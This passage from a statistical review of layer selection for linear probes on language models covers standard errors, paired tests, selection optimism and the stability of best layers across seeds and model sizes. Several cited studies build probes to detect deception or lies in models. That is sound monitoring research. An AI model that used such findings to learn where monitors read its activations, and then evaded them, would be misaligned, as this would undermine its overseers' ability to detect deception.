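| 0.38 | 12 / 18 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.929 |
| 0.44 | 14 / 21 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.915 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| 0.50 | 16 / 24 | 0.959 | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.937 |
| 0.56 | 18 / 27 | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.932 |
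| 0.63 | 20 / 30 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.919 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.928 |
| 0.75 | 24 / 36 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.969 | 0.925 |
| 0.88 | 28 / 42 | 0.937 | 0.964 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.967 | 0.915 |

The early layers are clearly worse in every column. From three eighths of the depth upward, the scores in each column are close together. Sadeghi and Becker say they vary by at most 0.04, and the widest spread in the table is 0.028, for truthfulness in Qwen.

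Within the flat stretch, the score for truthfulness in LLaMA falls by 0.023 between layers 14 and 28, which is about six standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. Layers 12, 14 and 16 are within 0.002 of one another, or half a standard error. With a test set of 50 true and 50 false answers, even the 0.074 gap between layers 14 and 4 would be less than twice its standard error of 0.040, calculated as though each layer had its own test set. A study that small could therefore struggle to tell its best layer from its worst, even with exactly this profile of scores.

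The best layer can differ widely between concepts even when the layers' scores are close. In LLaMA, the best layer is 14 for truthfulness and 28 for "unknown", but for "unknown" layer 14 scores 0.915 and layer 28 scores 0.921. A paper that reported only the best layers might conclude from this difference of 0.006 that LLaMA represents truth in the middle and its own ignorance near the end.

Sadeghi and Becker fixed a layer in advance, at 0.44 of the depth. In all nine combinations of model and label, the 95 per cent interval at that layer overlaps the interval at the best layer. In three of the nine, the fixed layer is the best one, so the overlap is automatic. In the other six, the two layers' scores differ by between 0.003 and 0.006.

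### Why overlapping intervals do not make two layers equal

Checking whether two layers' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the layers differ, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Suppose both scores have a standard error of 0.004. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds $2 \times 1.96 \times 0.004$, or about 0.016. But two independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.004$, and a gap above about 0.011 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

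The errors are not independent either, because every layer scores the same answers. If the test set happens to contain many easy questions, layers 14 and 16 both look better than they are, and the gap between them hardly moves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing language models question by question for this reason. The formula carries over to two layers:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\,\mathrm{SE}_2},$$

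where $r$ is the correlation between the errors of the two scores. If $r$ were 0.9, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.0057 to 0.0018, and a gap of 0.0035 would be enough.

When medical researchers compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, they need fewer patients to detect a difference if the tests' results are more strongly correlated. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many patients a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82. For continuous test results, it needs 2,807 patients in each group if the correlation is 0.3, and 909 if it is 0.8.

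The choice of comparison therefore decides how wide the plateau is, meaning the run of layers that the data cannot tell apart from the best one. For truthfulness in LLaMA, with a standard error of 0.004 at every layer:

| Comparison with layer 14 | Gap needed | Layers that tie with it |
|---|---|---|
| The two intervals must not overlap | 0.016 | 10, 12, 16, 18, 20 |
| Difference, as if from separate test sets | 0.011 | 12, 16, 18 |
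| Paired difference, if $r$ is 0.9 | 0.0035 | 12, 16 |

The value of 0.9 is an illustration. Neighbouring layers should correlate strongly, since each adds a little to the same running total, but they don't rank the examples identically. *HalluTracer* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be true by averaging the probe scores of all layers. In all 18 of its test conditions, the average beat the single layer selected on the training data, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUROC out of 100. This held whether or not the selected layer changed between data folds. Averaging would not have helped if the layers all made the same mistakes, so some of their mistakes must differ.

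For truthfulness and sentiment, the sweep kept only the final AUROCs, not the scores for individual examples, so nobody can compute $r$ from it. This matters most for truthfulness in Qwen, where layer 16 leads the fixed layer 14 by 0.005. If the errors were independent, that gap would be 0.9 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With $r$ at 0.8 it would be 2.1 standard errors, and with $r$ at 0.9 it would be 2.9. The overlapping intervals are therefore compatible with both a tie and a real difference. They do support the claim Sadeghi and Becker needed, that fixing the layer in advance lowered AUROC only slightly. Even if the errors were independent, the true loss behind the largest of the nine gaps, 0.006 for "unknown" in LLaMA, would be unlikely to exceed about 0.02.

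A paired test can also mislead in the other direction, by finding a difference between layers that are truly tied. The 5 per cent level assumes that researchers chose the two layers before seeing the scores. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, warns that anyone who searches among many methods will find some that look significantly different by chance. If ten layers were truly tied, with independent errors of equal size, the highest measured score would exceed the lowest by 3.1 standard errors on average, while a single planned comparison needs a gap of only 2.8 to be significant. If the errors were equally correlated across all the layers, both numbers would shrink by the same factor, so the problem would remain.

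Some gaps between layers are too small to show which layer is better, even if their scores are highly correlated. On the sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, Azaria and Mitchell's best layer scored only 0.002 higher than the last layer. If about half of the 245 sentences were true, each score has a standard error of 0.03. Even if the correlation $r$ between the two layers' scores were 0.99, the standard error of the difference would be twice the gap.

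### Seven answers to the same question

The Hanley and McNeil formula treats every answer as an independent draw, but TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, it includes several true answers that say in slightly different words that nothing much happens, and several false ones about watermelons growing in the stomach. A probe that gets one of these right will probably get its paraphrases right too. The 2,938 test answers come from only 409 questions, so they contain less independent evidence than the formula assumes, and the interval it gives is too narrow.

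Miller measured how much grouped questions affect the standard error of accuracy on three benchmarks. Accounting for the groups multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, where several questions share a reading passage; by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages; and by 3.05 on DROP, another reading test. In the worst case, all the answers in a group carry the same information, so each group counts as one observation. This would multiply the standard error for the TruthfulQA test set by about 2.7, to roughly 0.01.

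The actual factor for AUROC is probably smaller. If a question's wording raises the scores of all its answers, the true ones outrank more false answers to other questions, which raises AUROC, but the false ones also outrank more true answers to other questions, which lowers it. These effects partly cancel. Researchers have to measure how much, because it depends on the probe and the data.

Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate the standard error of the gap between two layers. They draw 409 questions at random from the 409 in the test set, allowing repeats, and take every answer to each question drawn. They then compute the AUROC at both layers, subtract one from the other, and repeat the process a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand differences estimates the standard error, and it accounts for both the pairing of scores across layers and the grouping of answers by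 question. Sadeghi and Becker resampled whole questions for their main experiments at the fixed layer, but missing scores prevented them from doing this for the comparison between layers. They note that their truthfulness intervals in the sweep are too narrow as a result.

### The winner's score is too high

A layer that comes first out of ten is probably a good layer that also had good luck. Selection optimism is the part that was luck. If $\hat{A}_\ell$ is the measured score of layer $\ell$ and $A_\ell$ its score on unlimited fresh data, then

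$$\text{selection optimism} = \hat{A}_{\hat{\ell}} - A_{\hat{\ell}}, \qquad \hat{\ell} = \arg\max_\ell \hat{A}_\ell.$$

Its size is easy to work out when $k$ layers are truly tied, each with standard error $\sigma$ and with the same correlation $r$ between any two. One part of each layer's error is then common to all of them and raises or lowers the whole profile. Only the rest helps to decide the winner. For normally distributed errors, the average optimism is

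$$c_k\, \sigma \sqrt{1-r},$$

where $c_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent standard normal numbers, about 1.5 for ten layers and 2.1 for 32. With 32 tied layers and 50 examples of each class, the winner overstates its AUROC by 0.04 if the errors are independent and by 0.013 if $r$ is 0.9. With the TruthfulQA test set the figures are 0.008 and 0.003. Real profiles have fewer serious contenders, so these are high estimates.

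Measurements on language models agree with this. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read spelling facts, such as a word's last letter or how often a given letter occurs in it, from the activations of 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each of the eleven tasks had about 800 examples, divided into three parts so that no word appeared in both training and test data. The team probed 12 evenly spaced layers and computed accuracy both at the best layer overall and at a layer chosen for each part by its accuracy on the other two. Accuracy at the best layer overall was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. For comparison, the standard error for 800 examples at an accuracy of 0.9 is 0.011, and the formula for 12 tied layers gives an optimism of 0.005 if $r$ is 0.9 and 0.012 if it is 0.5.

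Acharya and colleagues note that their check is not completely clean, because the probes that chose the layer for one part of the data had trained partly on that same part. In preliminary runs, they had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from. Larger models tend to be deeper, so the optimism from picking the best layer could alone have made them look better at spelling. They removed that advantage by probing 12 layers in every model, and the remaining optimism did not grow with depth.

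Two other studies of language models also suggest that choosing a layer or other setting on the same data used to score it inflates the score. *GateWatch* (2026), which builds monitors for language models, first chose each method's settings on the test data, then repeated the choice on separate validation data. Average accuracy over 24 tasks fell by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose layers on validation data and scored the chosen layer again on a test split. The test score was lower than the validation score in 9 of 12 models, as expected if selection inflates scores, but if increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 9 of 12 scores would fall about one time in fourteen.

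Choosing a layer on the test data can inflate its score much more when the test set is small and grouped. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) studied networks that process recordings of brain waves, not text. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 cases, the intermediate layer chosen on test data beat the network's output, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output. One dataset has only 159 test recordings, from four people, and its validation recordings come from other people. The measured increase therefore includes both luck in the test-chosen layer's score and the loss from choosing a worse layer on validation data.

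### Why the winner changes when its score does not

The factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ explains why the best score can be stable when the best layer isn't. Strong correlation between layers makes optimism small, so the top score barely changes from one sample to the next. But if ten layers are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, each still comes first in a tenth of all samples, however small the gaps between their scores.

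Near-ties behave almost the same way. Suppose the true AUROCs of two layers differ by $\delta$, and the paired standard error of their difference is $s$. The worse layer then wins with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $x$. Take layers 14 and 16 of LLaMA, assume that their measured gap of 0.001 is the true one, and let $r$ be 0.9. A new sample as large as the TruthfulQA test set would put layer 16 ahead 29 per cent of the time. With 50 examples of each class, it would do so 46 per cent of the time.

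Choosing the worse of two layers, however, lowers AUROC by only $\delta$, so the average loss from choosing by measured score is $\delta\,\Phi(-\delta/s)$. This is at most $0.17\,s$ for any $\delta$, because little is lost when the gap is small, and the wrong layer is seldom chosen when the gap is large. With 50 examples of each class and $r$ at 0.9, the average loss is at most 0.0015. When layers are tied, the top-scoring layer can be expected to change from sample to sample, even if the probes are good. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, which scores its probes by a partial correlation instead of AUROC, the top three candidate layers of Mistral 7B differ by 0.0006.

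When accuracy forms a smooth plateau across layers, the best layer usually moves only to a nearby one. It can move much further when accuracy has two peaks. For a word's last letter, Acharya and colleagues found one peak about a tenth of the way through every model, and a second rise past the halfway point that was much stronger in the larger models. They suggest that the early peak appears because the model copies the word's spelling to the next token, and that this is why the best layer in small models can be among the first few. Where the two peaks are about equally high, a few test words can move the best layer across half the network. The two layers would have nearly the same accuracy, but the conclusion about where the model works out the letter would be completely different.

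The bound on the performance lost by choosing the wrong layer also assumes that new examples resemble the ones used to choose it. That assumption failed in a test for Alzheimer's disease by Jeon and colleagues, where the validation and test recordings came from different people. They compared probes on a trained brain-wave network with probes on an untrained copy. Two runs selected different layers because the layers' validation scores were nearly tied. The measured benefit of training the network was 0.011 AUROC in one run and 0.104 in the other.

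## Does the same layer win when the examples are redrawn or the probe is retrained?

When several layers score nearly the same, chance alone should make the best layer change from sample to sample. The direct test is to keep the model fixed, repeat the selection with other examples or another random seed, and record the best layer each time. The few studies that have done this mostly found that the best layer changes while the score hardly does. The main exception comes from probes that score a perfect 1.0 at almost every layer, where the choice of best layer depends on the rule for breaking ties.

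### Five rounds of the same selection

*HalluTracer* repeated the selection for truth in 18 conditions, which combine six models with three sets of true and false statements. One of the sets, TrueFalse, comes from Azaria and Mitchell. The team split each set into five parts and ran five rounds. In each round they left out a different part, trained a probe at every layer on the other four, and selected the layer with the highest signal-to-noise ratio on the training statements:

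$$\mathrm{SNR}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\left|m_{\text{true}}^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{false}}^{(\ell)}\right|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_{\text{true}}^{(\ell)} + v_{\text{false}}^{(\ell)}\right)}},$$

where $m$ is the average score that the probe at layer $\ell$ gives to the statements of one class, and $v$ is the variance of those scores. In the table, the first number in each cell is the layer that won most often, counted from zero. The number in brackets is how many different layers won at least one of the five rounds.

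| Model | Layers in model | HaluEval2 | TrueFalse | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 18 (3) | 18 (1) | 12 (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 28 (2) | 21 (2) | 13 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 (3) | 19 (1) | 4 (5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 35 (3) | 44 (3) | 45 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 45 (2) | 60 (1) | 42 (4) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 39 (2) | 36 (4) | 18 (3) |

The same layer won all five rounds in only 4 of the 18 conditions. In the three conditions with four different winners, the most frequent winner won only two rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, a different layer won each round, so layer 4's place at the top of the list is arbitrary.

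These counts probably understate how much the winning layer would change with entirely new statements, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their statements. But the probes read attention heads instead of the residual stream, and each layer's score is that of its best head out of 28 or more. Choosing the best head adds another source of chance variation, so the winning layer might change less for probes that read the whole activation.

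The winning layer changed least on TrueFalse, with an average of 2.0 different winners per condition, and most on HELM, with 3.3. Sample size may be part of the reason, since each TrueFalse training set has about 2,500 statements with the rarer label and each HELM training set has about 1,200.

A count of winning layers doesn't show whether they are close together or far apart in the network. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which trains probes to detect made-up answers, found that the high-scoring layers were next to each other. In one test on a Qwen model, cross-validation selected layers 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93. If the winning layers in *HalluTracer* also came from such a band, most of the changes would be between nearby layers.

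### Averaging layers instead of choosing one

In *HalluTracer*, averaging all layers raised AUROC by 0.59 to 3.16 points out of 100 even in the four conditions where all five rounds chose the same layer, so avoiding an unlucky choice of layer does not seem to explain all of the gain. The gain depended mostly on the dataset. It was at most 1.03 points on TrueFalse, 1.22 to 2.24 on HaluEval2, and 3.16 to 5.15 on HELM.

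*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also found that averaging helped in all nine of its conditions, but only by 0.04 to 0.86 points. It averaged only a few selected layers, and its probes used the whole activation. A single attention head contains far fewer numbers and may lack some of the relevant information. *HalluTracer* provides some evidence of this on HELM, where replacing the heads with the residual stream raised the average's AUROC by about another 2 points. The gain from averaging on HELM may therefore be large partly because averaging made up for information missing from individual heads, and it will probably help less with probes on the residual stream.

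### Fifty rounds, with every winner counted

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports the full distribution of winning layers, although its probe predicts code correctness rather than truth. The prediction, made before a model writes any code, is whether the code will solve the task. The study randomly splits 444 programming tasks fifty times, with 80 per cent for training. For each split, it selects both the layer and the strength of the probe's regularization (a penalty on large weights) by cross-validation within the training part.

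| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times selected out of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 won most often, but in less than a third of the rounds. Two rounds picked at random agree on the layer about one time in five, compared with one time in eight if all eight layers were equally likely to win. The results therefore favor layers 29 and 30, but not strongly. The study describes the scores as a gentle plateau, and the winner should be least stable when scores are this close.

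A paper based on a single run of the selection would have reported one of these layers, with a 42 per cent chance of layer 31 or higher. Even layer 30 may not be the best in the model, because the study recorded only layers 29 to 36. Layer 29 won 13 times, and some of those wins might have gone to an earlier layer if the study had included it.

### Ten selections from the same data

The best layer can also change when the examples stay the same. Language models that reason step by step often keep checking an answer after they have found it. To reduce this extra checking, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in *BLADE* to detect when the reasoning so far is enough to answer correctly. They interrupted the model at many points and forced it to answer sixteen times at each point. They labeled the reasoning sufficient if all sixteen answers were right and insufficient if all were wrong,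 and discarded the rest.

Fu and colleagues' method selects four layers together. It first trains a classifier on the activations of all 36 layers and freezes it. It then gives each layer an adjustable weight and passes only the activations of the four highest-weighted layers to a second classifier. Training adjusts the weights so that the second classifier predicts the labels and imitates the first. They ran this selection ten times for each of two models, with the same data split but a different random seed each time.

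To compare the selected sets, they used the Jaccard index, the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Identical sets of layers have an index of 1. Two sets of four layers that share one layer contain seven different layers, so their index is 1/7, or about 0.14. The average across the 45 pairs of runs was 0.119 for Qwen3-8B and 0.133 for Qwen3-4B, so two runs shared fewer than one layer on average.

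Even random choices overlap sometimes. If two runs each drew four of the 36 layers at random, they would have no layer in common 61 per cent of the time, one layer 34 per cent of the time, and two layers 5 per cent of the time. The expected index is

$$\sum_{x=0}^{4} \frac{\binom{4}{x}\binom{32}{4-x}}{\binom{36}{4}} \cdot \frac{x}{8-x} \approx 0.066.$$

The measured overlap is about twice the 0.066 expected by chance. If all ten runs selected layers at random, the average overlap across the 45 pairs would typically differ from 0.066 by only 0.014, so the excess is unlikely to be luck. The procedure does favour some layers, but so weakly that one run's selection is little help in predicting the next.

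The Jaccard index ignores how close the layers are to each other. The sets {15, 19, 31, 35} and {16, 20, 30, 34} have an index of 0, although every layer in one is next to a layer in the other. Fu and colleagues also compared how each run ranked all 36 layers, and the average rank correlation between runs was within 0.012 of zero for both models. If every run had ranked the same region of the network highest, the correlation should have been clearly positive, so small shifts between neighbouring layers probably don't explain most of the disagreement.

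Meanwhile, the AUROC hardly changed across the ten runs. It averaged 0.871 for the larger model and 0.866 for the smaller one, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.003. Fu and colleagues conclude that the selected layers are one of many good sets, and that nobody should interpret them as the layers where the model does the relevant computation.

The choice of layer still matters, but much less when a probe reads several layers. Fu and colleagues also measured how well the probes worked when used to stop the model's reasoning, with a score that rises with tokens saved and falls steeply with accuracy lost. In Qwen3-8B, the four layers that the ten runs selected most often scored 0.213, and random sets of four averaged 0.166. The best single layer scored 0.100 and the worst −0.162. In Qwen3-4B, four evenly spaced layers and four adjacent middle layers each scored 0.176, and the selected set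 scored 0.175.

### Three seeds that all gave layer 2

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, then used probes to tell the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one. For Gemma-2-2B, Zolfaghari repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, retraining the copies each time. The best layer was 2 for every seed, with an AUROC of 1.0.

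All three seeds gave layer 2, but almost every later layer of the 26 also scored 1.0, and layer 2 is reported only because it was the first to reach that score. Reporting the last tied layer instead could have produced the same perfect agreement near the end of the network. The results do support the claim that the two copies become perfectly separable by layer 2, but they give no reason to think layer 2 is better than layer 12.

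The layer that looks best also depends on the measure. In Gemma-2-9B, selecting by AUROC gives layer 3 of 42, again because it is the first to reach the maximum of 1.0. The variance ratio, which has no maximum, peaks at layer 42 on the same activations.

The label was also suspiciously easy to read. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes told these copies apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from layer 1 onwards in all five models. Fine-tuning on different data therefore leaves differences that a probe can detect at an early layer. The direction that separated the control copies was nearly at right angles to the honesty direction, so the honesty probe was probably not just detecting these general differences. But when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC in Gemma-2-2B fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, barely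 above chance, though the copies in that test may have had slightly different training settings. The layer 2 probe therefore seems to depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

The same study could provide a better test. Before any fine-tuning, probes on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.746, 0.720 and 0.724 for the three seeds, well below the ceiling. The model is identical in all three cases, so the differences must come from the examples or from how the seed divided them. Differences of this size are expected, since the standard error is 0.016 with about 500 examples of each class. The best layer for each seed would show whether the same layer wins when scores are not near the ceiling, but the study lists only the scores.

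Probes often reach ceiling scores in research on deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes for deception that the model was told to commit reached an accuracy of 1.000 at all five layers tested, from layer 20 to layer 40. Bajwa and Poesio break ties with an explicit rule, taking the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. This makes the choice reproducible, but when several layers score at the ceiling, the rule selects the first of them without showing that it is better than the others.

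Very early layers can be poor choices. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared lie detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the detectors, but probes at those layers separated lies from honest answers weakly or not at all in most evaluations. The study used layers 22 and 36 for its main results instead.

### What the random seed changes

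"Three seeds" can mean quite different tests. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the program may use it to set a probe's starting weights, to divide the examples, or to fine-tune the model as Zolfaghari did. (Seeds for a model's original training are a separate matter.)

For the commonest probes, the seed for the starting weights should make no difference. The mean difference has no starting weights at all. Logistic regression with regularization looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimize

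$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the regularization. This function is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training that runs to the end reaches that point from any start, so retraining such a probe with ten seeds gives the same probe ten times. The agreement is no evidence that the layer is stable.

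The guarantee fails without regularization. When each activation has more numbers than there are training examples, many different sets of weights separate the examples perfectly, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the result depends on where training started and when it stopped. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, trained probes of this kind to read grammar, for instance that John is the one who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave". They had 48 sentences, used no regularization and stopped after 100 passes through the data. For Gemma-4 E4B, probes trained with the three seeds classified 29, 23 and 30 of the 48 sentences correctly at the same layer.

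The best combination of layer and tokens also changed with the seed. Lu and colleagues chose the one with the highest average score over three seeds. For the chat version of Gemma-4 E4B, that combination scored 0.646 with the first seed, while the best combination for that seed scored 0.667, a difference of one evaluated sentence.

Neural-network probes, like Azaria and Mitchell's, have no such guarantee, and neither does the selection procedure in *BLADE*. The ten runs in that paper show how much the selected layers can vary when only the seed changes. Using new questions would add another source of variation, which the experiment did not test.

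The seed that divides or draws the examples is the more important one for a layer claim, because it tests whether the layer would win again on other sentences. *HalluTracer* and the study of code correctness vary it and report the selected layers. Hardly anyone else does. Many papers repeat some part of their analysis, but they usually fix the layer first or report something other than the layer:

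| Study | What it repeats | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* | The probe, with three seeds | Accuracy at layer 35; the comparison of layers uses one seed |
| Lu and colleagues | The probe, with three seeds | Accuracy at the layer with the best average |
| *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* | The probe, with seven seeds at each candidate layer | The layer with the best average, and the spread of scores there |

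In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, the choice among the first three candidate layers makes little difference. Using the second or third instead of the first would change no model's score by more than 0.015.

Counting how many times each layer wins would often take little extra work. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) drew 200 bootstrap samples of its examples and recomputed the probe directions at all 16 layers each time. The average cosine similarity between the new directions and the original ones, where 1 means the same direction, was between 0.74 and 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in most cases from layer 6 on. The moral concepts were furthest apart at layer 0, so the winning layer is among those where the probe's direction is least certain. Recording which layer came first in each of the 200 samples would have shown whether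 layer 0 was a stable choice.

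## Do other training runs and model sizes put the signal at the same depth?

All the repeats so far kept the language model fixed. When other studies used the same statements and the same kind of probe on different models, the best layer for truth stayed at roughly the same fraction of the network's depth across model sizes, and chat training didn't seem to move it. Evidence from models pretrained again from a different random start covers refusal but not truth.

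### Comparing networks of different depth

Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, comes in seven sizes with between 24 and 80 layers. Layer 20 is near the end of the smallest model but only a quarter of the way through the largest, so researchers often compare models by relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. This works only if deeper models spread the same processing over more layers. An 80-layer model could instead finish that processing by layer 20 and use the other 60 layers for something new. In that case, layers with the same number, rather than the same relative depth, would do similar processing in both models.

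Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map $f_{\ell m}$ that predicts the large model's activation at layer $\ell$ from the small model's activation at layer $m$, and measured the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert h_{\text{14B}}^{(\ell)} - f_{\ell m}(h_{\text{1.5B}}^{(m)}) \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{14B}}^{(\ell)} \rVert}.$$

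The predictions were generally best between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 14 of the small model's 28, for example, should correspond to about layer 24 of the large model's 48. This supports the idea of stretching, but only for one pair of models. The maps predict whole activations, and truth may account for only a small part of each one.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares what each layer adds with the running total before that addition, in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. In much of the first half of the network, the additions partly cancel the total, and later they reinforce it. On a test of everyday language understanding, the switch came at 0.61, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.69 of the depth, from the smallest base model to the largest. Hu and colleagues call this stable. Two other measures, which use the logit lens, put the end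 of the main computation later in the same models, between 0.75 and 0.97 of the depth, and slightly later in the larger ones.

### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

The most direct evidence about truth comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version ends in "United States Marine Corps". The facts come from Wikidata5M, a large database, and cover 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties. The swapped-in answer is always true of someone else, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label.

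This matters for depth because a probe can succeed at early layers by detecting vocabulary. On 14 public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that a classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.70. On their own truth data, first-layer probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, so the words alone give little information about truth. The signal at later layers must come mostly from how the model combines the words with what it learned in training.

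The researchers trained a logistic regression at every layer of all seven base models, on 100,000 labelled statements. Its input was the activation at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template and comes after the statement.

| Parameters | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers after it | AUROC gain over last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
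| 1.5 billion | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

Across the seven models, the number of the best layer varies by a factor of four, but its relative depth stays between 0.64 and 0.80. Seven depths chosen at random would fall in a band that narrow about once in 11,000 tries. However, the models are closely related, so they are weaker evidence about language models in general than seven unrelated models would be.

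Reading each model at 0.7 of its depth, a fraction chosen with hindsight, misses the best layer by less than three layers in six models and by eight in the largest. Reading each model twelve layers before the end would miss by two to seven layers. Relative depth is usually the better guide here, though not in the 72-billion-parameter model.

Relative depth does not change steadily with model size. It falls from the smallest model to the next, rises at 3 billion parameters, falls twice and then rises twice. The largest model has the deepest peak, but if size made no difference, an order at least this close to a steady rise would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Small differences in relative depth mean little in shallow models, because moving the peak by one layer in the 24-layer model changes its relative depth by 0.04. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28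 layers, and their best layers are only one apart, although the larger model has five times as many parameters.

The results also fit the landmarks from the other two studies. If layers correspond by relative depth, as Csordás and colleagues found, layer 18 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model matches layer 30.9 of the 14-billion one, whose best truth layer was 31. Hu and colleagues put the switch from cancelling to reinforcing at layers 17, 17, 28 and 44 in the four sizes they tested, and the best truth layers for those sizes are 18, 19, 31 and 45. Truth may therefore be easiest to read just after a model stops overwriting its running total. This is only a suggestion from four models, and for the two smaller sizes Hu and colleagues measured the switch in versions trained further on mathematics.

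The best layer's advantage over the last layer is too large to be chance. Each of Wu and Wei's datasets has 36,000 test examples, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 a standard error of about 0.002. The advantage shrinks from 0.084 to 0.018 as models grow, but the probes' errors shrink too. In the paper's main experiments, with a million labels, single-layer probes fell short of a perfect AUROC by about 0.26 on the smallest model and 0.06 on the largest. Relative to those shortfalls, the best layer removes very roughly a quarter of the last layer's error in both models, so the last layer is a poor default even in a large model.

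The paper plots the full layer profiles but gives exact gains only over the last layer, so it is less clear how much the best layer gains over its neighbours. Part of the variation in peak depth between 0.64 and 0.80 may arise because neighbouring layers score about equally well, and a sweep with only a few hundred labels, as in many truth studies, might put the peaks at different layers.

### Other studies read large models much earlier

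The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B are almost the same size, and both have 80 layers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose layer 33 of the Llama model, at 0.41 of its depth, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) read from layer 22, at 0.28, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, according to *deception detection two signals*, an online account of an attempt to apply their method to another model. These layers come 31 and 42 layers before layer 64, the one used in the Qwen model, and size explains far smaller gaps within the Qwen family.

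The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Wu and Wei read activations at a token after the statement, so attention has to move the relevant information there first, which may take extra layers. Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the statement's own tokens. They also chose the layer whose probes transferred best to other kinds of truth, which need not be the best layer for any one kind. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deception and chose their layer using role-playing data.

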